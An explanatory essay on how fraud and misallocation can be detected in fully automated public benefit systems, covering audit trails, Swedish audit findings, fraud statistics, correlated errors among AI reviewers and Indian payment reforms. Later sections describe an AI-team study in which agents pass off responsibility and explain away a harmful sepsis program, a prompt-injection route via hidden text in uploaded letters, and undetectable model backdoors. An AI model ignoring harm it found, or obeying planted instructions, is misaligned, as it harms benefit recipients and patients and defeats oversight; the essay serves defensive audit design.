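# Detecting misallocation in fully automated decision systems with few human audit points

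## Automated decisions, audit points and misallocation

Automated decision systems are computer systems that apply a set of rules to decide individual cases, such as whether a family receives a benefit, which supplier gets an order, or which restaurant an inspector visits next. A *fully automated decision* is one that takes effect without anyone examining the case. Swedish public agencies have issued such decisions since the 1970s.

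When officials no longer handle individual cases, they have fewer chances to demand bribes or favour relatives. But there are also fewer people who might notice that something is wrong, and whoever controls the software, data and settings can influence every case at once. *Misallocation* means that resources go to people who are not entitled to them under the rules, or fail to reach people who are, whether through error, fraud or tampering. If nobody looks at the cases, someone has to deliberately build checks to detect misallocation.

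### One application, from form to payment

A hypothetical agency pays 600,000 grants of 1,000 euros a year to households below an income limit. Applicants enter their identity number, household members and bank account in a web form, which can't be submitted with a field missing. In a paper-based office, a clerk would have checked the applicant's identity card against the person holding it at this stage.

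The software next looks her up in the population and tax registers and copies her income into the case. A clerk used to request these records by letter or telephone, and might remember that the same address had turned up eleven times that month. The eligibility step compares her income with the limit, or runs her data through a statistical model that returns a score. If the budget cannot cover everyone who qualifies, a ranking step sorts the applicants and sets a cutoff. A caseworker used to sign the assessment, and a supervisor approved the list.

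The system then sends the bank a payment instruction with names, amounts and account numbers. Previously, a cashier who had no part in the decision checked the payment order against the signed approval before releasing any money. Finally, the system stores a record of the case, whereas the old office kept a folder with several people's handwriting in it.

The clerk, the supervisor and the cashier each stood at an *audit point*, a step at which someone or something independent of the decision can detect that it is wrong and leave a record. An audit point can be automated, as when a bank's computer rejects a payment because the account is in another name. A validation routine inside the agency's own program is a much weaker audit point, since a person who can alter the program can probably alter the routine too.

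The *audit trail* is the set of stored records from which somebody can later reconstruct a decision and its inputs. It has *integrity* if nobody has changed or deleted an entry since the system wrote it, and *completeness* if every decision that took effect has an entry. A trail can have integrity and still be incomplete. For example, if someone adds a name to the payment file after the decision step, the stored entries are unchanged but the extra payment has no entry.

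Software that only advises a person falls outside the definition of full automation. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, describes decision support as an arrangement in which software assembles the material and a case officer makes the decision. Many working systems combine automated decisions with decisions by officers. The software runs its programmed checks on every incoming case and immediately issues a decision if the case passes them all. If a case fails a check, it goes to an officer, who either decides it by hand or fixes the problem and runs it through the software again.

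An officer in the loop may not be an audit point, though, because they may not be allowed to act on the errors they notice. Riksrevisionen learned in interviews that officers handling parental benefit at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency were to carry out the step the system required and leave other suspected errors alone, trusting the programmed checks to stop the case again. Even when a common type of error had no programmed check, they were to take no action and respect the risk assessment the agency had made when it set up the system.

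### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Systems can decide eligibility using different technologies, and the choice affects what a checker can later establish. With a fixed rule, programmers translate the regulation into conditions, such as income below the limit, a child registered at the address, and no other benefit for the same period. The same facts always give the same answer, and a checker can use the regulation to work out what the answer should have been.

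A learned model derives its scoring from past cases. Its rule consists of fitted numbers and a threshold that nobody wrote down as a rule, so a checker who disagrees with a score cannot tell from the regulation alone whether the model has a weakness or someone has tampered with it. An AI agent receives a goal and instructions, often in ordinary language, and chooses its own steps, such as which register to query, whether to write to the applicant and how to interpret the reply. It may take different steps on two runs of the same application.

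*Discretion*, in the sense relevant to corruption, is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules allow. A fixed rule leaves the official no discretion. An automated agent that weighs conflicting documents does work that used to require discretion, but no official now has that freedom.

### Error, fraud and compromise

Misallocation can be a wrong payment or a wrong refusal. *Diversion* is misallocation that someone arranges for their own or an ally's gain. How misallocation can be detected depends partly on its cause. Honest errors include a mistyped income limit or an out-of-date register. In applicant fraud, the system correctly applies the authorised rule to a false statement. In a *compromised system*, someone has altered the inputs, rules, model, settings or outputs so that the system no longer applies the authorised rule. That person may be an employee, a contractor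 or an intruder using an employee's access.

If a compromise at the invented agency diverted 1,200 of the 600,000 grants, it would misdirect 0.2 per cent of them, or 1.2 million euros out of 600 million. On an average day, three or four of the about 1,640 grants paid would go to the wrong place. No budget report would reveal this. If the budget is fixed and the ranking step sets a cutoff, the diversion would also push up to 1,200 entitled households below the cutoff, and they would be wrongly refused grants.

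Auditors would also have to pick out diversion on this scale from many ordinary errors. In 2016 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency examined 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases by hand. Riksrevisionen reports that 10 per cent of the cases contained an error and that 2 per cent of all days paid for were wrong. The errors came from applicants, and some were deliberate. If the invented agency had the same 10 per cent error rate, it would have 60,000 faulty cases a year, and the 1,200 diversions would make up one in fifty of them, so a wrong payment found by an auditor would most likely be an ordinary error.

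The auditor may also examine a diverted grant and approve it. *Audit sensitivity* is the probability that an audit of a misallocated case detects the misallocation. If an insider has changed the income figure in the agency's database, and the auditor consults only that database, the grant looks regular and the sensitivity is close to zero.

### Klitgaard's formula

Why anyone expects automation to reduce corruption is easiest to see from a formula by Robert Klitgaard, a scholar of development policy. Klitgaard (1998), in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, defined corruption broadly as "the misuse of office for unofficial ends" and summed up where to expect it:

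C = M + D − A

In *Remarks By Robert Klitgaard at the Carter Center Conference*, Klitgaard argues that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. It tends to occur where a person or organisation has monopoly power over a good or service, can decide who gets it and how much, and answers to nobody. He also calls corruption a crime of calculation, because many officials give in when the bribe is large, the risk of detection small and the penalty light. He argues that clear rules leave less room for corruption than systems that rely mainly on officials' discretion.

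*Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, traces the formula to Klitgaard's 1988 book *Controlling Corruption* and calls it "affirmatively misleading". It is misleading if read as arithmetic, because monopoly and discretion have no common unit, and a plain sum implies that a cut in discretion helps by the same amount whatever the values of the other two terms. Klitgaard proposed using the formula for "vulnerability assessments" of institutions, and it works better as a list of things to inspect.

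Automation lowers D for the officials who used to handle cases, but it may raise M. A grant agency already has a monopoly over its grant, but automation may reduce the number of people inside the agency who share control of it. In Sweden, county administrative boards handled driving licence matters until January 2010, when a single national agency took them over and automated learner's permits in the same month. The Swedish Tax Agency used to choose which returns to examine by hand based on what local offices knew about people in their area, and it now selects them centrally by risk. Both changes make treatment more uniform, but they also allow whoever can adjust the central system to affect the whole country. Some of the clerk's discretion has also moved to whoever chooses the threshold and the data source.

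Automation may also lower A, which would increase corruption under the formula. Whether it has done so is partly an empirical question, and the Swedish audit provides unusually good evidence.

### The Swedish audit of 2020

Until 2020 nobody had compiled how many decisions Swedish agencies automated. For *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office surveyed the 14 agencies it had identified as automating decisions, and 13 answered. By their own estimates, those 13 made 148 million decisions about private individuals and companies in 2019. Of these, 137 million passed through automated processes and 121 million, or 82 per cent of the total, were fully automated.

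The decisions came from 112 processes, most of them introduced after 2000. All 13 agencies relied on fixed rules, and none used AI to make a decision. Three used AI in an automated process, but only to sort incoming information or pick out cases for an officer.

The auditors then used interviews and internal documents to study one process at each of three large agencies. The table shows the extent of automation and the checks each agency made on fully automated decisions after they took effect.

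| Process | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated | Later checks on fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit, Social Insurance Agency | 3.3 million | 56% | None after June 2020 |
| Personal income tax, Tax Agency | 6.7 million | 89.7% (figure includes sole traders) | Small random sample, which left out returns that taxpayers approved unchanged |
| Learner's permits, Transport Agency | 353,000 | 56% | None since 2018 |

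Automation brought gains, though they were unevenly documented. Twelve of the 13 agencies reported that people got decisions faster. For parental benefit, the share of applicants with an answer within 30 days rose from 88 per cent in 2013, the year before automation, to 94 per cent in 2014. Administrative costs fell in all three processes, but the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Ten agencies said that equal treatment had improved because every case now went through the same checks. This is plausible, but the claim rests on the agencies' own impressions, and Riksrevisionen found no analysis that had measured the effect.

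The auditors' main criticism was that the agencies did too little to find out whether automated decisions were correct. The Social Insurance Agency had an internal unit that regularly examined a selection of payments. After June 2020 it dropped automated decisions from the selection to concentrate on mistakes by officers, and the targeted checks meant to replace those reviews had not begun by October. The Tax Agency did no quality review of fully automated decisions, on the grounds that it tested its IT systems. The Transport Agency sampled fully automated permits until 2018 but stopped because it never found an error in the samples.

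The Transport Agency's reasoning is understandable but not very reassuring. A modest sample will often miss a fault that affects one case in 500, and a reviewer working from the same data as the software will miss a false input however large the sample is. System tests can show that the program treats test cases correctly, but not that last month's payments went to the right people.

None of the three agencies had discovered a programming error in the process under study. However, 12 of the 13 agencies surveyed had found wrong decisions in their automated processes, most often caused by applicants' unintentional mistakes. Most said that their own follow-up had caught such decisions, but almost as many said that a member of the public had contacted them or that an officer had noticed.

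Tips are likely to miss wrong payments here. The parental benefit system did not issue full or partial refusals; an officer always made those. The permit system did not refuse anyone either. This protected applicants from being wrongly refused by a machine, but it meant that the decisions no person examined were the ones that gave applicants what they had asked for. An applicant who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it.

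Some records were also incomplete. When the Social Insurance Agency's lawyers reviewed automated decisions on a related benefit, for parents who stay home with a sick child, they found very little material in the case files, although the system had collected many facts before deciding. They could not fully judge whether those facts had been sufficient. The Tax Agency, however, could trace which data the system had fetched and which checks a return had gone through.

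Riksrevisionen excluded information security and IT security from its audit, so the audit does not address compromise from within. Its findings concern error and applicant fraud. But the finding on weak follow-up also applies to insiders, because an agency that does not review its automated decisions afterwards will not find an insider's diversions through such reviews either.

### Since 2020

In its follow-up report of March 2025, four years after its critical audit, Riksrevisionen (2025) concluded that the three agencies had done little to follow its advice to check their automated decisions. The Social Insurance Agency said that development work was under way. The Tax Agency and the Transport Agency had not increased the number of checks. The Transport Agency had slightly raised the share of permits it automated, which the auditors had also recommended.

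The follow-up gives no new count of automated decisions, and the more recent figures measure other things. *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?* (Birath, 2024), a survey of Sweden's largest agencies for the professional association Akavia, found that just over half used AI in their work and the rest planned to. That use can mean drafting letters, so the survey doesn't show whether the 2019 finding that no agency let AI decide cases still holds. For EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI*, 12 national audit offices examined their governments between May 2024 and December 2025. It reports that many countries are moving quickly from plans to action and that their readiness varies.

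In October 2025, Australia's information regulator searched public sources to find out whether 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions were doing so. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the regulator could not tell for 74 per cent of them. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions. An outsider would have to find out that an agency automates decisions before being able to check them.

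## What human steps in a decision catch, and what they miss

The clerk, the supervisor and the cashier in the old grant office helped to detect misallocation, although none of them had the job of catching corrupt colleagues.

A supervisor who signs a list of approvals gives each case a second look, however brief. A clerk who has worked in the same district for years may know that nobody has lived at an applicant's address since a fire. An investigator can ask her two years later who told her to hurry a file along. Her notes and signature stay in the folder, so a colleague who wants to slip in a false case has to forge something. Human steps also take time, so if a payment order waits two days on the cashier's desk, anyone with a suspicion has two days to stop it.

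An agency that automates these steps loses all of this at once. How much that matters depends on how often people in such positions detect and report wrongdoing.

### How organisations discover fraud

The broadest figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. The survey yielded 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. Each investigator described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025.

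The table shows how the fraud first came to light, for the main methods, and how long the typical scheme had run by then.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
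| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. Tips from employees therefore uncovered nearly a quarter of all the frauds, considerably more than internal audit did. Automated monitoring uncovered slightly fewer frauds than were found by accident.

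These are shares of the frauds that somebody discovered and investigated. They do not measure how likely a given fraud is to be discovered, and they exclude any database compromise that nobody has found. Small frauds are probably under-represented too, because the investigators reported only their largest case.

The 3 per cent probably understates the value of monitoring. Just under half of the victim organisations monitored their data proactively. Their median loss was $70,000, against $150,000 in the others, and the typical scheme lasted 9 months instead of 16. Monitoring may deter some people and stop others before their scheme grows large. But well-run organisations may both monitor their data and catch thieves early by other means.

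Colleagues can notice evidence that transaction records don't contain. In 84 per cent of the cases, the investigators recorded at least one behavioural warning sign, most often that the fraudster was living beyond their means. Hindsight may inflate this figure, and many honest people overspend. But colleagues can see a fraudster's new car even if the fraudster has falsified every record in the database.

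In a fully automated agency, many of the insiders best placed to divert money work in IT. The main perpetrator worked in an IT department in only 74 of ACFE's cases, about 4 per cent. Either few IT staff steal or few organisations catch those who do.

### Many small chances of a report

A human step can protect money even if the people in it are not especially vigilant. Suppose that people still handled payments at the invented agency, and that each of the 1,200 diverted grants had a 0.5 per cent chance of attracting someone's attention and leading to a report. Each grant would then have a 99.5 per cent chance of passing without a report. If the grants are independent of one another, the chance that all 1,200 pass is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,200 times, so:

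P(at least one report) = 1 − 0.995^1200 ≈ 0.998

The agency could expect about six reports over the year. If the diverted payments were spread evenly, the chance of at least one report would pass 50 per cent after 139 payments, or about six weeks.

The 0.5 per cent is an invented figure, and the result is sensitive to it. The result is even more sensitive to the assumption of independence, which fails if one circumstance silences many witnesses at once. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

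| Assumption about the 1,200 diverted grants | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 0.5% chance of a report | 99.8% |
| Each has an independent 0.05% chance of a report | 45% |
| Each has an independent 0.5% chance, but there is a 40% risk that everyone who could notice is colluding or relies on the same false record | 60% |
| One person handles all of them and decides once whether to report, with a 0.5% chance of doing so | 0.5% |

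In the third row, the chance of a report cannot rise above 60 per cent, however many payments are diverted, because in the other 40 per cent of scenarios nobody is able or willing to report anything.

Two or more people colluded in 49 per cent of ACFE's cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. The median duration was 12 months in all three categories, although larger groups should have been caught sooner if each extra participant added a chance of a leak. Larger groups may offset that risk by together disabling more of the controls.

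Schemes by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Executives can override controls, and subordinates who fear the same boss may all stay silent.

Witnesses can also all miss the same error without being corrupt. Ten clerks who consult the same altered database will all find the same false figure. Instructions can have a similar effect. The Swedish officers who were told to leave suspected errors alone were all likely to leave the same kinds of error unreported, no matter how many officers there were.

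One remedy is to have someone else periodically take over a person's work. About a quarter of the organisations in ACFE's survey did this by rotating jobs or requiring staff to take holidays. Frauds there lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 elsewhere, and the median loss was about half as large. This is again only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a replacement has not agreed to keep quiet or grown used to the odd cases.

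### Reviewers who defer to the software

Many agencies have a person check what the software recommends, but it is doubtful that this person catches much. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can reliably do this checking, and Green concluded that most research contradicts that assumption.

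A main reason human reviewers miss problems is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less closely. It leads people to fail to act when the system raises no alert, or to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Both mistakes are likely in a compromised system, where a diverted grant would reach the reviewer with an ordinary score, a complete file and no warning.

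The police cases Green describes show how strong this deference can be. London officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. The officers were not required to follow the software in either city.

The *override rate*, the share of cases in which officials depart from the software's recommendation, does not by itself show how well oversight works. A rate close to zero may mean that officials approve recommendations without scrutiny, or that the software is usually right. A high rate does not show that officials are catching errors. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with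 the same risk score. Green concludes that people override algorithms often enough in some settings, but typically in the wrong cases.

It would be more informative to compare the share of wrong recommendations that officials override with the share of correct ones they override. To calculate these shares, the agency needs a set of cases whose right answer it has established in some other way. One encouraging example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores reports of possible child neglect and staff decide which to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the model's errors.

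Much of this research tests whether people improve a prediction, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence. Detecting diversion is a different task. A clerk who can't tell whether a risk score of 7 should have been a 5 may still recognise a bank account she has seen on nine other applications. Green's evidence is therefore a strong argument against relying on people to review a system's decisions, but a weaker one against the value of having someone with local knowledge see them.

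Automation can also erode that value. Green cites research in which people lost skills and felt less responsible for the outcome after software took over parts of their task. An officer who sees only the cases the software rejected will gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

### Two signatures

Another common safeguard, the *four-eyes principle*, requires two people to approve a decision. The reasoning is that a briber then has to corrupt two officials, and each official risks the other refusing the bribe or revealing it.

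Laboratory experiments give this idea surprisingly little support. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that corrupt behaviour increased in a standard corruption game when the four-eyes principle applied. Arguments for maximising one's own profit dominated the messages between team members and crowded out altruistic arguments, which may explain the increase.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four eyes principle to the people offering the bribe. It had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which the principle reduced it.

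Three experiments with mixed results are not enough to abandon the second signature. The teams in Schikora's game also differ from the clerk and cashier in the old grant office. Team members decided together, could discuss the choice, and stood to profit from a corrupt one, while the cashier took no part in the decision and gained nothing if it was favourable. The experiments do suggest that a second approver is a poor audit point if the two approvers can strike a deal, and that adding a person to a decision does not necessarily add an independent check.

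### AI reviewers and their shared mistakes

An agency could try to replace the lost clerks with several AI reviewers that flag anything suspicious. Unlike a human supervisor, each could read all 600,000 applications in full. The idea is likely to appeal to governments that are short of staff. Caputo (2026) points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government reduces its expert workforce.

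The many-witnesses calculation applies to AI reviewers only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

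Models from the same company resembled each other most, so buying from different suppliers helps somewhat. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could approve an AI decision-maker's faulty decisions for the same reason.

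There is a simple way to express how much independence a panel of reviewers has. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of reviewers and φ is the average correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always fail on the same cases. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much information.

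Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent reviewers. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. People also share mistakes, but to a lesser degree, and Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 6 independent reviewers across three such datasets.

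Unanimous agreement among the models was only limited evidence that an answer was correct. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong.

Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the models in these tests are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. When models failed on a legal question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per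 cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Instead of taking a majority vote, an agency could examine every case that at least one model flags, just as one employee's tip is enough to start an investigation. This would use the panel better, because for 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer.

Sending every disagreement between models to a person would also raise false alarms. Kohli's nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so a person would have had to review all of those, and the rule would still have missed the 29 items on which all nine models made the same mistake. Routine grant applications would probably cause less disagreement, since Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on too. But even if the models disagreed on only 5 per cent of applications, the invented agency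 would have to examine 30,000 cases a year by hand.

All of these figures concern accidental errors. A deliberate compromise of the system can be worse, because if all nine models read the same falsified case file, adding a tenth would not help.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) builds on Kohli's formula but looks for a signal from outside the panel instead of adding more judges. It argues that average measures of independence can overlook a check that is useful mainly in a small, identifiable group of cases. Diversion cases are probably such a group. For example, asking the bank whether an account belongs to the applicant adds nothing in most cases, but it may be decisive in the few where someone has replaced the account number.

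### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Even an AI reviewer that could recognise a problem may not look for it or act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model, for five Claude models from Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target of catching nearly all cases and a limit on cost, but no program could meet both. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part.

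With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In the transcripts, teams tested the finished program and discovered the harm less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm when they discovered it. Some agents passed responsibility to another agent, and some explained the harm away.

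Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. The evidence was weaker in a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles. There the gap was 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours explained it consistently for only one model.

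Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat was also unreliable. The most effective arrangement combined a written safety specification from the project manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and authorized to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

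None of these agents was looking for fraud, and all of them were cooperating on a shared goal, so the results apply to grant payments only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because an AI agent assigned to verify household size may well disregard a suspicious account number. An agency that divides a file among several AI reviewers should probably also make one of them responsible for checking whether the money reaches the right people.

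A clerk who distrusts her superiors can take her suspicion to the police or a newspaper, but that AI reviewer would still lack this option. Its alerts go to the address in its settings, which the person who compromised the system may be able to change.

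## How removing discretion changes who can divert resources

Automating clerks' work removes people who might notice theft, along with any clerks who were stealing. Whether this reduces theft overall depends on how much the old staff diverted and on who can divert money after they leave. Some of the best evidence on how much the old staff diverted comes from India, where economists worked with two state governments that introduced new payment systems in randomly chosen areas.

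### Two experiments in India

Both experiments involved the national employment guarantee scheme, which offers rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials record who worked and for how long. A dishonest official can add days to a real worker's record, or list workers who don't exist, and keep the extra wages. Economists call the gap between what the government pays out and what households receive *leakage*.

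*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh, which the state introduced in random order across 157 sub-districts with 19 million inhabitants. Workers who had collected their wages at a post office now went to a bank's agent in the village, who could check their fingerprints before paying. About two years later, the researchers measured leakage by comparing official payment records with what households said they had received. Leakage was about 31 per cent of spending in sub-districts still waiting for the cards. It was nearly 13 percentage points lower where the cards had arrived, a reduction of 41 per cent. The government spent about as much as before, so more of the money was reaching workers.

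Only about half of the payments in the card areas had moved to the new system by then, so a complete changeover might have had a larger effect. The reform changed both how workers proved their identity and who handed them the cash, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The reform in Bihar changed the role of officials above the village councils. Councils used to request money in advance, based on a forecast, and two levels of these officials had to approve each request. Officials who can hold up a transfer can ask for a share of it. Under the new system, the council entered the workers' names and the wages owed in a database, and the money came directly from a state account. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) compared 69 randomly chosen administrative blocks that used this system with 126 that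 did not. The blocks had a combined population of about 33 million.

Reported spending fell by roughly a fifth, but a separate household survey found no change in the work people did or the wages they received. There were also fewer fake households on the payrolls, and the median wealth reported by local programme officials fell. These three measures come from different sources and all indicate less theft.

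In Bihar, leakage fell when the state removed two approvals, which suggests that more approvals do not always mean more safety. But the reform also created an audit point, because a council now had to name the workers before it received any money, and somebody outside the council could check whether those people existed.

Both states still relied on a local official to record whether someone had done the work, which was the most important decision. The experiments are therefore good evidence that automating payments can reduce theft by the people who handle them, but weaker evidence about an agency where software also decides who is entitled to payment.

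### Entitled people shut out, doubtful borrowers let in

A stricter check can stop money from reaching the people it is meant for. In Andhra Pradesh, workers without a card could still collect their wages the old way. Jharkhand, another Indian state, was less lenient when it introduced fingerprint checks in shops that distribute subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) evaluated this change in a randomised experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries.

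The fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage by itself. It reduced the value of benefits received by 10 per cent for households that had not previously linked an identity number to their ration card. The state later used the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Leakage then fell considerably, but so did the amount of food that households received. The state delivered less grain to shops that should have had some left over according to the records. Where the shopkeeper had already sold that grain on the side, customers bore part of the shortfall.

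An agency that counts only the money it stops from going out will record both a blocked thief and a blocked widow as savings.

The US Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 and 2021 had the opposite problem. It provided about $800 billion in forgivable pandemic loans to small businesses. Private lenders processed the applications and could largely rely on what borrowers certified. They earned a fee on each loan, and the government guaranteed the loans. Some lenders were traditional banks, which often knew their customers. Others were financial technology companies, or *fintechs*, which took applications online and automated much of the processing.

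In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) checked Paycheck Protection Program loans for signs of misreporting: businesses missing from official registers, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with the same firm's application to another federal programme. These signs were concentrated in the loans of certain fintechs. Fintechs' rate of suspicious lending in 2021 was four times the rate at the start of the programme. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as others.

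A suspicious loan is not necessarily fraudulent. Borrowers also chose their lenders, so fraudsters may have sought out the companies with the weakest checks. Not all fintechs had high rates of suspicious loans, which suggests that the problem was lax checking combined with a fee for every loan, rather than automation itself. Still, much of the information that exposed these loans already existed when the lenders approved them, but nobody had compared it.

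### Where the opportunity goes

Once software decides the cases, anyone who wants to divert grants has to influence something the software depends on. The table compares a clerk who sells approvals with the main points of compromise in the invented agency.

| Who diverts the money | Who must cooperate | What one act can move | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in the old office | The clerk and the buyer | One grant | The clerk's notes and signature, and the buyer's memory |
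| Applicant who has learned the rule | Nobody else, apart from people who lend identities or accounts | One grant, but the act is cheap to repeat | Similar applications, shared accounts or phone numbers |
| Data supplier | One person with access to a register | One grant, or thousands after a bulk change | The register's own log, which the agency may never see |
| Editor of rules and settings | One person, or two if changes need approval | Every case that the setting affects | An entry in the change log, and a shift in who gets approved |
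| Model developer or vendor | One developer or a small team, with nobody at the agency | Any case with a hidden feature, at every agency that uses the model | Code history and training data, but perhaps nothing visible in the finished model |
| Administrator who can override | One person | One grant, or many through a bulk function | An override entry, unless the administrator can edit the log |
| Sender of the payment file | One person and the holders of the receiving accounts | A whole day's payments | A difference between the decisions and the bank's records |

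*Applicants* can divert resources without access to the system. Suppose the grant depends on the household's total income, and the form asks the applicant to list the household's members. She can leave out a partner who earns well and is registered at his mother's address. If she gets the grant, she can tell others how to do the same. If an AI agent reads the supporting documents, an applicant may also be able to upload a letter containing hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction.

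*Data suppliers* include registries, employers who report wages, and companies that sell address or credit data. If an employee at the tax office lowers a cousin's recorded income, the grant agency will apply its rules correctly to a false figure, and nothing in its own audit trail will look wrong.

*Editors of rules and settings* can favour people without touching any individual file. Someone could add ten points to the ranking score of every applicant in a municipality where an ally is standing for election. The recipients need not know, and all of them may meet the income limit. Households elsewhere lose out when they drop below the cutoff. For an AI agent, the setting may be a written instruction, such as to accept letters from a particular advice centre as proof of income. A reviewer could read that instruction without suspecting that the centre sells the letters.

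*Model developers* can build in a preference that is harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical construction for a hidden trigger, a slight change to an input that flips the model's decision. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered model's output differs from the unaltered model's. Such testing before purchase would therefore not rule out a hidden trigger.

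This kind of fraud has happened with simpler software. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security for an association of US state lotteries, wrote code that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year. His access to the software was enough to rig the draws, but he needed friends and relatives to collect the prizes. Investigators uncovered the scheme after looking into a jackpot ticket whose owner refused to come forward, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

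Administrators need some power to override automated systems, because the systems make mistakes and applicants have emergencies. That power can extend to steps that look purely technical, such as assigning cases. At Madagascar's main port, for example, somebody manipulated the software that assigned import declarations to customs inspectors. An administrator who can also edit the log can remove the main trace of an override.

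*The sender of the payment file* acts after the decision, so no test of the eligibility rule will reveal the diversion. The invented agency's average daily file contains about 1,640 grants worth 1.64 million euros, which is more than the compromise in the running example diverts in a year (1.2 million euros). If the sender replaces account numbers, the entitled households will soon complain that their money has not arrived. Adding extra payments draws less attention because nobody is waiting for them.

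### One setting and many sales

If the old office had 200 clerks and a corrupt clerk sold one approval a week, or about 50 a year, diverting 1,200 grants in a year would take 24 clerks and 1,200 buyers. If each grant had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being reported, as before, the ring would have a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through the year unreported.

A person who changes a setting takes the main risk once. Suppose a colleague reviewing the change has a 20 per cent chance of recognising it as corrupt. That is 40 times the risk of a single sale, but the editor has an 80 per cent chance of getting away with all 1,200 grants. The review would have to catch 99.8 per cent of corrupt changes to put the editor in as much danger as the clerks. In practice some risk remains after the change, since recipients may talk or an auditor may notice the pattern, but the editor can reduce it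 by favouring people who don't know they have been favoured.

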